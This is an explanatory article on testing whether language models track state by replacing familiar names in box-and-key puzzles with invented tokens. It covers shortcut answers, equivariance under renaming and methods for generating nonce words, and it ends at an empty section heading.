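# Testing whether language models track state from context: replacing familiar words with invented tokens

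## State tracking, word meanings and why a test can confuse them

State tracking is the ability to report correctly what is true after a sequence of changes. A person who reads that Ann opened two boxes and then shut one can tell that the other is still open. Researchers test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for this ability with short texts about boxes, beakers or light switches. Most of these texts are in ordinary English, which models have been trained on extensively. A model may therefore give the right answer because it followed the changes, or because the words alone made that answer likely. One way to tell which is to replace the meaningful names in the test with made-up strings, explain to the model what the strings mean, and see whether its score changes.

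*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. A prompt is the text that a user gives the model, and the model answers by continuing that text with likely tokens, one after another. It learns which tokens are likely during pretraining, a long phase of training on next-word prediction over an enormous body of text. Whatever it learns about "open" comes from the sentences in which the word occurs, so it learns the word's meaning together with which words to expect around it.

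An expectation of this kind, which the model learned in training, is a natural-language prior. It persists even when a prompt contradicts it. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) study prompts that redefine familiar words, for instance "mouse" as "letter". They treat the usual meaning as a default that the new definition has to override.

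### A world of two boxes

Many tests ask for the answer in a small logical notation, functor(argument)=value. The functor names a property, the argument label names the thing that has or lacks the property, and the value is True or False. Yang and Ettinger (2023), in *Can You Follow Me?*, used this format to test ChatGPT on a world of boxes and keys. A smaller world will do here. Suppose that a prompt contains these lines:

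```
Meaning:  OPENED(X)=True means that X is open at this moment.
          OPENED(X)=False means that X is not open at this moment.
Start:    OPENED(BOX-1)=False, OPENED(BOX-2)=False
Step 1:   Open BOX-1.
Step 2:   Open BOX-2.
Step 3:   Close BOX-1.
Question: OPENED(BOX-1)=?  OPENED(BOX-2)=?
```

The right answer is False for BOX-1 and True for BOX-2. The order of the steps matters: swap steps 1 and 3, and both boxes end up open. (In Yang and Ettinger's world nothing ever closes, so the order makes no difference there. The closing action is in this example to make it count.)

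The right answer also depends on the definition, because in English a box that someone opened and then shut may or may not count as "opened". If we changed the first line so that True meant "someone has opened X at some point" and False meant that nobody has, the right answer after the same three steps would be True for both boxes.

Both dependencies fit into a line of notation. Write $s_0$ for the starting state, $a_1, \dots, a_T$ for the actions and $D$ for the definitions in the prompt. Then

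$$s_t = u(s_{t-1}, a_t), \qquad \text{answer} = r_D(s_T)$$

where $u$ is the rule by which an action changes the state, and $r_D$ reads off the final state in the vocabulary that $D$ lays down. (The state has to include whatever the definitions can ask about, such as whether anyone ever opened the box.) A model tracks state, in the sense used from here on, if its answers depend on the sequence of changes and on the definitions in the same way. Alter the steps or the definitions so that the right answer changes, and the model's answer should change with it. Alter something irrelevant, and the answer should stay put.

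This definition is behavioural. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, instead define state tracking as the process of maintaining and updating an internal representation of a system's condition. The behavioural definition does not specify a mechanism, which seems prudent, since Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* that models can answer box questions without updating a state step by step. But under the behavioural definition, a single right answer never establishes tracking, because dependence only shows up across several variants of the same problem.

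### Right answers without tracking

If the test stopped after step 2, the prompt would contain the words "Open BOX-1" and "Open BOX-2", and the question would contain OPENED(BOX-1) and OPENED(BOX-2). A procedure that writes True wherever it finds a matching string would get full marks without using the definition or the order of the steps. Yang and Ettinger warned of this risk that a model might copy from the sentences describing the actions without converting them into states. The procedure fails at step 3 because the words "Open BOX-1" are still in the prompt when BOX-1 is no longer open. A test without any closing action lacks this check.

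A more capable shortcut is to answer with whatever usually follows an action of that kind. In stories, manuals and program code, a sentence about opening something tends to come before a state in which the thing is open, and a sentence about closing it before a state in which it is closed. A model that has learned this pattern can get all three steps right, including the last, without using the definition. It would fail under the other definition, in which True means that someone has opened the box at some point, because it would still tend to answer False for BOX-1 when the correct answer is True.

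Such habits can attach to objects as well as to actions. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, describe a model that places a key in a box because keys and boxes turn up together in text, whatever the story said about the key. Kim and Schuster (2023) point out in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* that eggs often end up in a bowl. They also noticed that a single word can be enough to determine a beaker's final state in Alchemy, a set of puzzles about seven beakers of coloured liquid. An instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" leaves that beaker empty regardless of what it held before.

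A model can also do well without knowing what any of the words mean, by repeating the previous state. If the prompt or the model's own earlier answer contains the state after step 2, repeating it after step 3 gives True for both boxes, which is right for one of the two. With twenty boxes and one change per step, repetition gets nineteen out of twenty right.

Each instruction in the Alchemy dataset's puzzles affects at most two of the seven beakers, and an earlier study had asked for the state of the beakers after every instruction. Kim and Schuster counted 62.7 percent of those states as identical to the initial state. In another 24.9 percent, the beaker had held liquid at the start and ended up empty, often because of a single emptying instruction. By their count, only the remaining 12.4 percent really tested whether a model had tracked the changes through the text.

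Later tests account for this. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) groups scores by the number of operations that affect the box being asked about, because copying the initial description gives the correct answer when that number is zero. Rezaee and colleagues compare their models with a "stateless" baseline, which answers from the starting state and ignores every update.

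Kim and Schuster turned their worries into four requirements for a fair test. The states being tested should not follow patterns that are likely in the pretraining text. No single word or phrase should reveal a state without the preceding text. The other two requirements apply when researchers include worked examples in the prompt or train the model on them. The examples should share few words with the test questions, and it should not be possible to solve a question by filling in new names in an example. The second requirement is hard to meet in English because the verb for an action and the adjective for its result are often the same word.

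### What renaming takes away

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about AI researchers who gave a program's main loop the suggestive name UNDERSTAND. He advised them to call it G0034 and see whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). *Truly Part of You*, an essay on reasoning from Read the Sequences, quotes a more general form of the test, in which the programmer puts machine-generated symbols in key places to "see if he still admires his system".

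McDermott was worried about the people reading the program, which ran the same way under either name. With a language model, the name is part of the input, so changing it can change the output. The experiments in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) relied on this by replacing the labels negative and positive with labels such as foo and bar, so that a model had to infer what the labels meant from the examples in the prompt.

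In the two-box example, ZEM replaces OPENED, and MIP-1 and MIP-2 replace BOX-1 and BOX-2. ZEM and MIP are "invented tokens" in a slightly loose sense, since a model may split one made-up name into several actual tokens. Each needs a gloss, a sentence in the prompt that defines it: "ZEM(MIP-1)=True means that the box MIP-1 is open at this moment." Step 3 becomes "Close MIP-1", and the right answer is ZEM(MIP-1)=False, ZEM(MIP-2)=True. The rules, the number of steps and the pattern of True and False stay the same.

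The string-matching procedure now finds nothing in common between "Open" and ZEM. The model can't rely much on habit either, because it has no experience of how closing a box affects ZEM. It has to use the gloss to determine whether ZEM concerns the present moment or the whole history. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning with rules that have exceptions, also uses invented words because they carry no associations, so a model cannot answer from memorised knowledge of the world. A well-chosen invented token has no old meaning for the model to overcome, unlike a redefined word, such as "mouse" used to mean "letter".

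The removal is incomplete, though. MIP-1 has to appear in both the action sentence and the question to identify the box, so a model can still match labels. In a world with only one functor, it could flip the value beside any label that an action mentions, which gives the right answer to the example above without using the gloss. A second functor for the same boxes, such as whether they are locked, makes this shortcut harder because the label alone no longer determines which value to change. The English verb "Open" also remains, so the model can still draw on what it knows about opening boxes. The hope is that it now needs the gloss to get from that knowledge to the answer.

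Replacing familiar words with invented tokens does not prevent a model from copying earlier states. Copying ZEM(MIP-2)=True from one line to the next takes no more understanding than copying OPENED(BOX-2)=True, so a model that only repeated old states would score the same before and after renaming. Someone who compared only those two scores might mistake the copying for robust tracking. Researchers have to address this problem through their choice of questions and scoring method.

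Renaming measures only how much of a model's score remains when the names carry no meaning of their own. Researchers run the test twice. The familiar-word condition uses names such as OPENED and BOX-1. The renamed condition replaces each name with its own invented token and otherwise keeps the rules and answers the same. The gap is the first score minus the second. If a model got 80 questions out of 100 right with familiar words and 50 with invented tokens, the gap would be 30 points. Those 30 points depended on the names in some way, but they may not all have come from shortcuts, since the renamed prompt also gives the model more to look up.

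Benchmark users usually see only the first of those numbers, under a heading such as "state tracking" or "reasoning". Mitchell extends McDermott's complaint to these headings, arguing that researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to test, and readers then take a high score as proof of the skill. This is a problem of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about what it aims to measure. The paper advises benchmark builders to measure the phenomenon "and only the phenomenon", and mentions commonsense reasoning as an area where it is hard to tell a model's reasoning from the knowledge it already had. It is also hard to separate the two in a state-tracking test that uses familiar words.

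The difference matters in practice when an organization has its own vocabulary. A company's stock system might have a field RELEASED that turns True when a manager approves an order, while the goods are still on the shelf. A model that earned its benchmark score by relying on the usual meanings of words such as OPENED may wrongly report that the goods have left the building. The company's software will also be full of function names that appear nowhere in public text, and for these the model may have no usual meaning to rely on.

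## Building two versions of the same test

Writing the familiar prompt by hand and then editing the names risks introducing other small differences. It is safer to have a program keep track of a made-up world and turn its record into text twice, once with familiar names and once with invented ones. Yang and Ettinger's test of ChatGPT is a good running example because its world is so small. Yang's doctoral thesis, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), reprints the study and calls the test SitTest.

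### A world that a program can keep track of

SitTest's world contains ten boxes and ten keys. The prompt adds a story about an agent looking for a way out, but the story doesn't affect the answers. The answers depend on 20 values, which record whether each box has been opened and whether the agent has obtained each key. All 20 start as False. Each step opens one box and retrieves one key, so exactly two values become True and stay True.

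A simulator for this world keeps a table with 20 rows. At each step it writes True in two rows and saves a copy of the table. The saved copies are the answer key, so nobody has to work out the answers by reading the text.

The copies have other uses. Yang and Ettinger queried ChatGPT after every step as well as at the end, to find out where its errors began. They also started some prompts partway through a sequence. For these they left out the early steps and presented the state that those steps would have produced as the starting state. This let them separate two things that otherwise grow together in SitTest: after $t$ steps exactly $2t$ values are True, so a longer sequence also means a more complicated state. (ChatGPT did better when the early steps were missing, so complicated states alone did not explain its errors.)

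The next task is to sample action sequences. A SitTest sequence has at most ten steps, because by then every box is open. Yang and Ettinger used 50 sequences per setting. Each began with 2, 3 or 5 worked steps, for which the prompt supplies the answers, followed by a random number of further steps, up to a total of ten.

In a richer world, the sampler has to check the table before picking an action. Kim and Schuster did this for their Boxes task, in which objects move in and out of seven boxes. Their program samples only operations that the current state allows, so no instruction removes a book from a box that doesn't contain it.

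### From the record to the prompt

A SitTest prompt opens with instructions. Step 0 follows, in which nothing happens and the prompt lists every starting value. After that come the worked steps, then steps without answers, and finally a test step with a query about all 20 values. Here is a cut-down version with three boxes and three keys, in condensed wording and without worked steps after step 0:

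```
There are 3 boxes (BOX-0 to BOX-2) and 3 keys (KEY-0 to KEY-2).
OPENED(BOX-2)=True means that BOX-2 has been opened, False that it has not.
OBTAINED(KEY-1)=True means that KEY-1 has been obtained, False that it has not.
```

Step 0: Do nothing. All values are False.
Step 1: Open BOX-2 and retrieve KEY-1.
Step 2: Open BOX-0 and retrieve KEY-2.

OPENED(BOX-0)=?    OPENED(BOX-1)=?    OPENED(BOX-2)=?
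OBTAINED(KEY-0)=?  OBTAINED(KEY-1)=?  OBTAINED(KEY-2)=?
```

The renamed version uses names from Yang and Ettinger's published example:

```
There are 3 boxes (jqC-0 to jqC-2) and 3 keys (bsS-0 to bsS-2).
NvSWxzvJb(jqC-2)=True means that jqC-2 has been opened, False that it has not.
B(bsS-1)=True means that bsS-1 has been obtained, False that it has not.
```

Step 0: Do nothing. All values are False.
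Step 1: Open jqC-2 and retrieve bsS-1.
Step 2: Open jqC-0 and retrieve bsS-2.

NvSWxzvJb(jqC-0)=?  NvSWxzvJb(jqC-1)=?  NvSWxzvJb(jqC-2)=?
B(bsS-0)=?          B(bsS-1)=?          B(bsS-2)=?
```

In both versions the right answers are True, False, True for the boxes and False, True, True for the keys. Yang and Ettinger drew new random names for every test case so that the quirks of one string could not affect the whole result.

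Both prompts above contain glosses. Yang and Ettinger present the glosses as explanations of the invented names. A familiar-word prompt could probably do without them, since most readers can guess what OPENED means. But if only the renamed prompt had glosses, the two versions would differ in both names and amount of explanation, and the performance gap would reflect both.

The form of the question should stay fixed for the same reason. Kim and Schuster found that GPT models were less accurate when asked about one box at a time than when asked about all of them together. But Flan-T5, a smaller model, often described only the first box when asked about all of them. Yang and Ettinger sent their worked examples either in one long message or as a pretend conversation, and the scores usually differed by less than five percentage points. Either format will do, as long as both versions of the test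 use the same one.

### What renaming should do to an answer

Let $x$ be the familiar-word prompt and $f(x)$ the answer that a solver gives to it. Let $r$ be a renaming, which swaps each chosen name for its invented partner and leaves the rest of the text alone. (This $r$ has nothing to do with $r_D$ in the previous section, which read an answer off a state.) A correct solver satisfies

$$f(r(x)) = r(f(x)).$$

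On the left-hand side, someone renames the prompt and then solves it, while on the right they solve the original prompt and then rename the answer. In the example, the answer to the original prompt is OPENED(BOX-2)=True. Renaming that answer gives NvSWxzvJb(jqC-2)=True, which is also the right answer to the renamed prompt.

*Names Don't Matter* (Işık and Li, 2026) states this condition for formulas and programs, where a variable can be called x or y without changing the meaning. The paper divides the vocabulary into interchangeable symbols and those with a fixed identity. A renaming shuffles the interchangeable symbols one for one and leaves the fixed ones unchanged.

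Database theorists have long required the same of queries. *Expressiveness and Complexity*, part of a textbook on database theory, calls a query generic if renaming all the constants in the database before running it gives the same result as renaming them in the output afterwards. If the query mentions any constants by name, those must stay unchanged. Surinx, Van den Bussche and Virtema point out that this requirement coincides with a definition of "logical" that Alfred Tarski proposed in 1966.

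BOX-2 fits these definitions easily because it is only a label, but OPENED does not because it has a meaning in English. The formula applies to OPENED only because the prompt includes a gloss explaining the word, and the renaming also replaces OPENED inside that gloss. Without the gloss, replacing OPENED with NvSWxzvJb would remove necessary information, so even a perfect solver would have to guess.

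#### Why a symbolic program passes

Yang and Ettinger note that simple string matching and a table of values are enough to solve every SitTest problem. Such a program would read the glosses, record which functor stands for "opened" and which for "obtained", and make a row for each label. At each step it would find the row whose label matches the one in the sentence and write True there.

The program uses the spelling of a name only to check whether two names are the same. If every name gets a new spelling, and different names get different spellings, each check gives the same result as before. Apart from spelling, the two tables match at the start, and each step changes the same rows in both, so they still match at the end. The printed answers therefore differ only in their names.

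In *Theorems for free!*, Wadler (1989) derives results of this kind from a program's type, which specifies the kinds of data it accepts and returns. A function that has to work on lists of anything can't examine the items, so it can only rearrange, drop or repeat them. For example, reversing a list of letters and then converting each letter to its numerical code gives the same result as converting first and reversing afterwards.

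A function that removes odd numbers from a list behaves differently because its output depends on the items' values. Given the list 1, 2, 3, it leaves 2, and adding one then gives 3. If we add one to each number first, the list becomes 2, 3, 4, and the function leaves 2 and 4.

Wadler also shows that if a program can test two items for equality, the result holds only for one-to-one replacements. A state tracker needs that equality test. If BOX-0 and BOX-1 both became jqC, the instruction "Open jqC" could refer to either box.

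#### Why a language model may fail

Işık and Li explain that a standard language model has a separate learned representation for every token, and that these representations carry biases that depend on the name. The model therefore starts with different representations for the pieces of NvSWxzvJb than for the pieces of OPENED, and its later steps are not guaranteed to treat them alike.

Işık and Li built a variant of the transformer, the network design behind most language models, and proved that the formula always holds for it. The variant processes one copy of the input for each interchangeable symbol. In each copy, that symbol has its own marker and the other interchangeable symbols share one placeholder. The same weights process every copy, so renaming the symbols only changes the order of the copies. They tested the design on copying sequences and on logical formulas, which are very different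 from chat.

They also use a measure of how closely an ordinary model obeys the formula, called alpha-covariance. The tester gives the model $n$ renamed versions of one problem, undoes the renaming in each answer and counts how many different answers remain. If there are $u$ of them, the measure is

$$1 - \frac{u-1}{n-1}.$$

With five renamings and two different answers, it comes to 0.75. If all five answers agree, it is 1.

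This measure doesn't require an answer key, so it can't detect a model that is consistently wrong. Every correct solver satisfies the formula, but so do many bad ones. A model that writes False for everything scores a perfect 1, so accuracy in each version still matters.

### Checking that only the names changed

A prompt template is a better way to make the two versions than find-and-replace. The template has a numbered slot for each name, and the slots are filled from a list of familiar names or a list of invented ones. Find-and-replace can also change text that should stay the same. For example, a script that changes BOX-1 to MIP-7 will also turn BOX-10 into MIP-70. SitTest's published example has a functor called B, and a script that tried to change B back into OBTAINED would also damage the word "Boxes".

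The generator can then replace each slot's invented name with the familiar one, which should reproduce the familiar prompt and its answer key character for character. As a second check, a small symbolic solver can work out the answers from both finished prompts. If its answers match both keys, the generator has not renamed the prompt without the key, or the key without the prompt.

Both checks can miss an invented name that is also an ordinary word in the instructions, so the generator should search for those, as well as for familiar names left behind by mistake. In the renamed prompt above, OPENED should be gone, but the "opened" in the gloss should remain.

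The test generator should also fix the order of the questions before it picks any names. If it lists them alphabetically, renaming changes the order, so questions about the same values appear in a different order in each version. *Expressiveness and Complexity* gives an example of a request with a similar fault, which is to return the first item in the machine's storage order. This doesn't qualify as a query, since the result depends on how the machine represents the data and can't be determined from the data alone.

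The program that reads the model's answers can also cause scoring errors. ChatGPT did not always keep to the required format, so Yang and Ettinger used text patterns to pick out the functors, labels and values. A pattern written for names like OPENED might accept only capital letters, reject NvSWxzvJb(jqC-2)=True, and so count a correct answer as wrong. A tester can check for this in a minute by running the correct answers in both vocabularies through the program and confirming that both get full marks.

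The two versions will still differ in some ways. An invented name may be longer than the word it replaces or split into more tokens. Choosing names carefully can reduce this difference but seldom removes it.

### Which names to replace

A designer has to decide which words count as names and which stay fixed. In a world like SitTest's there are four levels of renaming, shown here with the familiar-word version for comparison:

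| Names replaced | Step in the prompt | Value in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Open BOX-2 and retrieve KEY-1 | OPENED(BOX-2)=True |
| Functors | Open BOX-2 and retrieve KEY-1 | NvSWxzvJb(BOX-2)=True |
| Argument labels | Open jqC-2 and retrieve bsS-1 | OPENED(jqC-2)=True |
| Functors and labels | Open jqC-2 and retrieve bsS-1 | NvSWxzvJb(jqC-2)=True |
| Functors, labels and action verbs | Tolp jqC-2 and wem bsS-1 | NvSWxzvJb(jqC-2)=True |

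Replacing only the functors breaks the resemblance between "Open" and OPENED. Replacing only the labels leaves that resemblance in place and removes whatever the model associates with strings such as BOX-2. If both changes together lower the score, testing each of them alone may reveal which one is responsible. Yang and Ettinger ran every combination in the table except the last. (With five worked steps, ChatGPT did best when only the labels were new.)

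SitTest keeps "Open" and "retrieve" in English at every level. The glosses are also in English, and the instructions still use the words "boxes" and "keys". SitTest removes natural-language priors from the vocabulary of the answer but not from the description of the events.

This is a weakness if the tester wants to know whether a model would follow changes with meaningless names, because SitTest's arrangement can't show that. But the arrangement is quite realistic for a chatbot that will read instructions in English and fill in a form with strange field names.

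To test that, the designer has to rename the verbs and define them in the prompt. One option is a gloss such as "to tolp a box is to open it". This adds a translation step, but once the model has translated the verb, it can again use its usual expectations about opening.

The other option is to state only the effect: "After 'Tolp X', NvSWxzvJb(X)=True." If the prompt also drops the English gloss for NvSWxzvJb, it no longer refers to opening. The familiar-word version must then include the matching rule, "After 'Open X', OPENED(X)=True", even though it sounds pedantic. Otherwise the model is given the rule in the renamed version but has to infer it from common sense in the familiar one, which could make the renamed version easier.

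Renaming at any level leaves SitTest open to the label-matching shortcut described in the previous section, because each label goes with only one functor and nothing ever closes. A solver can get full marks by writing True beside every label that appears in any step, even if the verbs are Tolp and wem. The worked steps show this pattern, since the values that turn True always belong to the labels in the action sentence.

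Yang and Ettinger knew that simple solutions existed, and they saw this simplicity as part of the test's value, because a model that struggles even here has a basic problem. That argument is fair for models that fail, but it doesn't help explain why a model succeeds. To interpret a success, the test's world needs a closing action and a second functor for the same labels.

### Shortcuts that depend on the world's rules

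Kim and Schuster's Boxes task uses ordinary words, and its world is designed to block shortcuts. It has seven boxes, each of which holds at most three objects and starts with two on average. The objects come from a list of 100 common nouns for things that could plausibly fit in a box, such as book, rock and brain. Twelve random operations then put objects into boxes, take them out or move them between boxes. The model answers a question about every box at the start and after each operation, which makes $7 \times 13 = 91$ questions per scenario.

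The main defence against natural-language priors is placing objects in boxes at random. Knowing what "brain" means doesn't help a model predict whether the brain is in Box 4 or Box 5. Kim and Schuster also left out any operation that empties a whole box, which would have revealed the box's contents by itself, as "Drain the fourth beaker" does for the beaker in Alchemy.

In one variation they added the instruction "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6", which doesn't name the objects, so the model has to track what is in Box 2 at that point. In another, the text says just "the guitar" when a box contains only one, although there are guitars of different colours elsewhere, and the answer has to give the right colour. Matching labels isn't enough for either variation. SitTest has nothing comparable, because each of its steps names both things it changes. If the world included a closing action,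 a step such as "Close the box you opened last" would make a similar demand.

Kim and Schuster also changed words, but only in the worked examples, so that these differed from the test questions. The examples put biscotti in Container A, while the questions still put books in Box 0, and the two share no words except "the" and "into". In their first experiment, which used worked examples and no further training, only GPT-3.5 did well at the task. With the mismatched examples, its accuracy dropped slightly for boxes affected by more than two operations. This makes it unlikely that the model was just copying the examples with new words filled in. The mismatched examples don't test the model's expectations about the words in the questions, because those words stayed familiar.

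Drożdż and Heilbron argue that following objects through abstract locations such as Box 1 and Box 2, as the Boxes task requires, is fundamentally different from the updating people do when they read a story. They found that models did far better with more natural narratives than earlier work had suggested. Invented names make a prompt even less like a story, so a low score in the renamed condition is weak evidence about how well a model follows ordinary prose.

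Tang and colleagues examined the inner workings of models and found a gap in the carefully designed Boxes task. When an instruction removed an object from a box, the models tended to mark the object as gone from everywhere, regardless of which box it had been in. This always gives the right answer in the original task, because every object exists only once and the sampler never removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it.

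Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of prompt in which the habit gives a wrong answer. In one, the hat is in Box 3 and the instruction removes it from Box 0, so it should still be in Box 3. CodeLlama-13B wrongly dropped the object in 84 percent of these prompts, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B in 49 percent. When two boxes held objects with the same name and the instruction removed one of the objects, the rates were 56 and 27 percent. When an object left one box and later went into another, the rates were 62 and 1 percent.

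Renaming the hat and the boxes in the original task would not have exposed a solver that deletes objects from the whole world, because such a solver satisfies $f(r(x)) = r(f(x))$ and also gets the right answers in that task. To detect this error, the simulator has to allow duplicate objects, objects that return, and instructions that have no effect, and the generator has to include such cases in both versions of the test.

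## Choosing the invented tokens

A test generator fills each name slot in its template from a list that the researchers choose. Yang and Ettinger used random strings such as NvSWxzvJb. Other researchers have used made-up words, numbered placeholders, symbols from a rare script and ordinary words from an unrelated field. All of these remove the familiar name, but each introduces something new that can affect the score.

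### Kinds of replacement

A random string such as NvSWxzvJb removes meaning most thoroughly, since presumably no model has learned to associate it with anything. But the model has to reproduce all nine letters in the right order and case every time it writes the name.

A nonce word is a made-up word that follows the spelling patterns of a language, such as Kitylu in *DERELAB*. It fits into an English sentence like a noun, so the prompt stays closer to ordinary prose, but it may resemble real words.

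Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, replaced the names in computer programs with placeholders such as class1, method1 and var1. Placeholders are short, and models have seen plenty of them in code. Unlike random strings, they also show what kind of thing each name stands for. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) uses func0 and var0 as a reference point between informative and misleading names. In a state-tracking test, shuffling the numbers keeps them from revealing the order of events. If the generator instead numbers things in the order the story mentions them, var1 is always the first thing to change.

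Symbols from a rare script are unfamiliar and look short on the page, but a tokenizer may still split each one into several tokens. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced programming symbols such as + and keywords such as "while" with symbols from Caucasian-Albanian, an extinct alphabet.

Real words from another field are easy to read and write. Le and colleagues used medical terms, including adrenaline_fd and glucagon_d6. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) asked models to work out the next state of a game from its formal rules. They tested the original names and three kinds of replacement: placeholders (term1, term2), neutral nouns such as "chair" and "forest", and random strings of five to eight letters and digits.

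A real word still has its own meaning, though, and the line between neutral and misleading is thin. *On the Lexical Superstition* also has a condition in which the new names come from another, randomly chosen program. Those names were never chosen to deceive, but they suggest a different program, and the condition is called "Confusing". (Researchers in planning have picked misleading words on purpose.)

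| Replacement | Example | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | NvSWxzvJb | Almost no meaning | Many tokens, hard to copy |
| Nonce word | Kitylu | Reads like a word | Accidental resemblance to real words |
| Numbered placeholder | var1 | Short and easy to copy | Reveals role, may reveal order |
| Rare script | Caucasian-Albanian letters | Unfamiliar symbols | May split into several tokens |
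| Word from another field | glucagon_d6, chair | Familiar spelling | Has a meaning of its own |

It helps to test both random strings and neutral nouns, because they have different weaknesses. Both remove the helpful meaning of the original words, so if the score drops with random strings but not with neutral nouns, the model probably has trouble with the strings themselves. If the score drops by a similar amount with both, spelling is a less likely explanation.

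### Three ways to generate names

Each SitTest instance needs four invented names: two functors, a prefix for the boxes and a prefix for the keys. For each name, the generator picks a length from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and then draws that many random ASCII characters (the letters, digits and punctuation on an English keyboard). Allowing only letters is safer, because a bracket or an equals sign inside a name would break the notation.

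The boxes' shared prefix, such as jqC, lets the model infer that they are the same kind of thing. A designer can remove that hint too by drawing a separate string for each box, but this makes the list of names to distinguish much longer.

*DERELAB* generates its nonce words with a Markov model, which picks each letter according to the few letters before it. The program first counts how often each letter follows each short sequence in a list of reference words. It then builds new words, choosing common continuations more often than rare ones. It keeps separate counts for the beginning, middle and end of a word. Without these, it might start a word with "ng", which is common at the end of English words but not at the beginning.

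*DERELAB* uses Kneser–Ney smoothing, a standard correction, to give a small probability to sequences that never occur in the reference list and would normally get zero. The program can also set a word's ending to make the word look like a noun or an adjective. Each candidate must then pass a legality check, and filters remove real English words and candidates with repeated characters or unpronounceable consonant strings.

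The third method builds words from the model's own vocabulary. Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*, studied puzzles about number words in ten languages. To prevent models from using prior knowledge of those languages, they replaced every meaningful part of a number word with a dummy word. They made each dummy word, such as "gbaifi" or "pagig", by joining tokens of at most three characters from the tokenizer's vocabulary. They allowed only Latin letters and excluded digits, which could have interfered with the arithmetic.

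Joining tokens does not guarantee that the tokenizer will split the word at the same places. If the generator draws "th" and "e", the result is "the", which is a single token and a real word. The generator therefore has to run the finished word back through the tokenizer.

Bhattacharya and colleagues also found that an unfamiliar name can make a problem harder by hiding its structure. In some versions of their puzzles, an invented word between two number words stood for an operation such as addition. When the number words were invented too, models did worse on average than with no operation word at all. The researchers suggest that it was hard to tell the numbers from the operations. The notation functor(argument) avoids much of this problem because the brackets show which name is the functor and which is the argument. These roles are harder to identify in a sentence such as "Tolp jqC-2 and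 wem bsS-1".

### Why each instance needs new names

Like Yang and Ettinger, Bhattacharya and colleagues drew new names each time they repeated an experiment. One reason is statistical. Suppose that scores vary from one story to another with standard deviation $\sigma_w$, and that the choice of names shifts them with standard deviation $\sigma_n$. If a test has $n$ instances and all of them use the same names, the variance of the average score is

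$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{n} + \sigma_n^2,$$

whereas with new names for each instance it is

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_n^2}{n}.$$

In the first formula, the second term stays the same however many stories the tester adds. If the choice of names typically moves the score by 5 points, a test with fixed names is off by about 5 points even with a thousand stories. Choosing new names for each of 50 stories reduces this error to about 0.7 points.

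The other reason is that published names end up in training data. NvSWxzvJb now appears in a paper and a doctoral thesis, next to a sentence explaining that it means "has been opened". A model trained on either text may be able to interpret the name without the test's explanation. Publishing the generator does much less harm than publishing a fixed list, if testers draw new names each time.

Fixed names make a test easier to repeat exactly, which is why Le and colleagues made all their replacements deterministic. Saving the random seed, the number that determines the generator's choices, makes a test with random names just as repeatable.

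### Faults to screen for

**One-letter names.** When lengths from 1 to 10 are equally likely, a tenth of names have one character. SitTest draws four names per instance, so without further screening about a third of its instances ($1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$) should contain at least one such name, like the functor B in the published example. A functor called A or I would look like an English word, and one called X would clash with the instructions, where X stands for any number ("jqC-X"). A minimum length of about five, as in the game-playing study by Świechowski and colleagues, prevents these problems.

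**Collisions.** Two draws can produce the same name. With upper- and lower-case letters, this should happen at least once in about 6 percent of 50-instance SitTest runs, nearly always because of one-letter names. It would do little harm in SitTest, because even if both functors had the same name, the labels would still show which values belong to boxes and which to keys. But if the same box could be both open and locked, identical functors would make the question unanswerable. Similar names can also cause errors. A model may confuse jqC with jQC, and a program that reads the answers may find "Abc" inside "Abcd".

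**Accidental meaning.** Filtering out real words is not enough, because an invented token can still resemble one. *DERELAB* gives Kitylu, Atool and Deraw as names that could stand for kinds of tool, but "Atool" contains the word "tool". *Words that make SENSE* (2026), a study of the sensory associations of words, used a stricter filter. It discarded any nonce word that shared a stem with a dictionary word, sounded like one, or could be turned into one by adding, removing or changing a single letter. This filter would have removed Atool, which is one letter away from "tool", and Deraw, which is one letter away from "draw".

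Some generators keep traces of meaning on purpose. *PhantomBench* (2026) blends parts of real words to make plausible names for concepts that don't exist, such as "entermolecule" from "enteric" and "macromolecule". Such names would work poorly in a state-tracking test because a reader can guess roughly what they are about.

It is less clear whether the sound or spelling of a well-screened nonce word still matters. In *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters* (2026), the combined judgement of three language models agreed with people's choices about nonwords on 80.8 percent of 440 items, which suggests that people and models find similar hints in the letters. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), however, concludes that models show little of the sensitivity to parts of words that governs how people process made-up ones. A test designer doesn't have to settle this if the generator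 assigns names to meanings at random and draws them afresh each time, because a name that happens to suggest "open" will then stand for "locked" as often as it stands for "open".

Short strings are rarely new. There are only 140,608 three-letter combinations of upper- and lower-case letters, and many of them must already occur somewhere as abbreviations or variable names. Well-known nonce words have the same problem. "Wug", for instance, comes from a classic test of children's grammar and appears in many linguistics texts. An exact-match web search catches some of these cases, but it can't prove that a string was absent from a model's training data.

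### When the tokenizer changes the score

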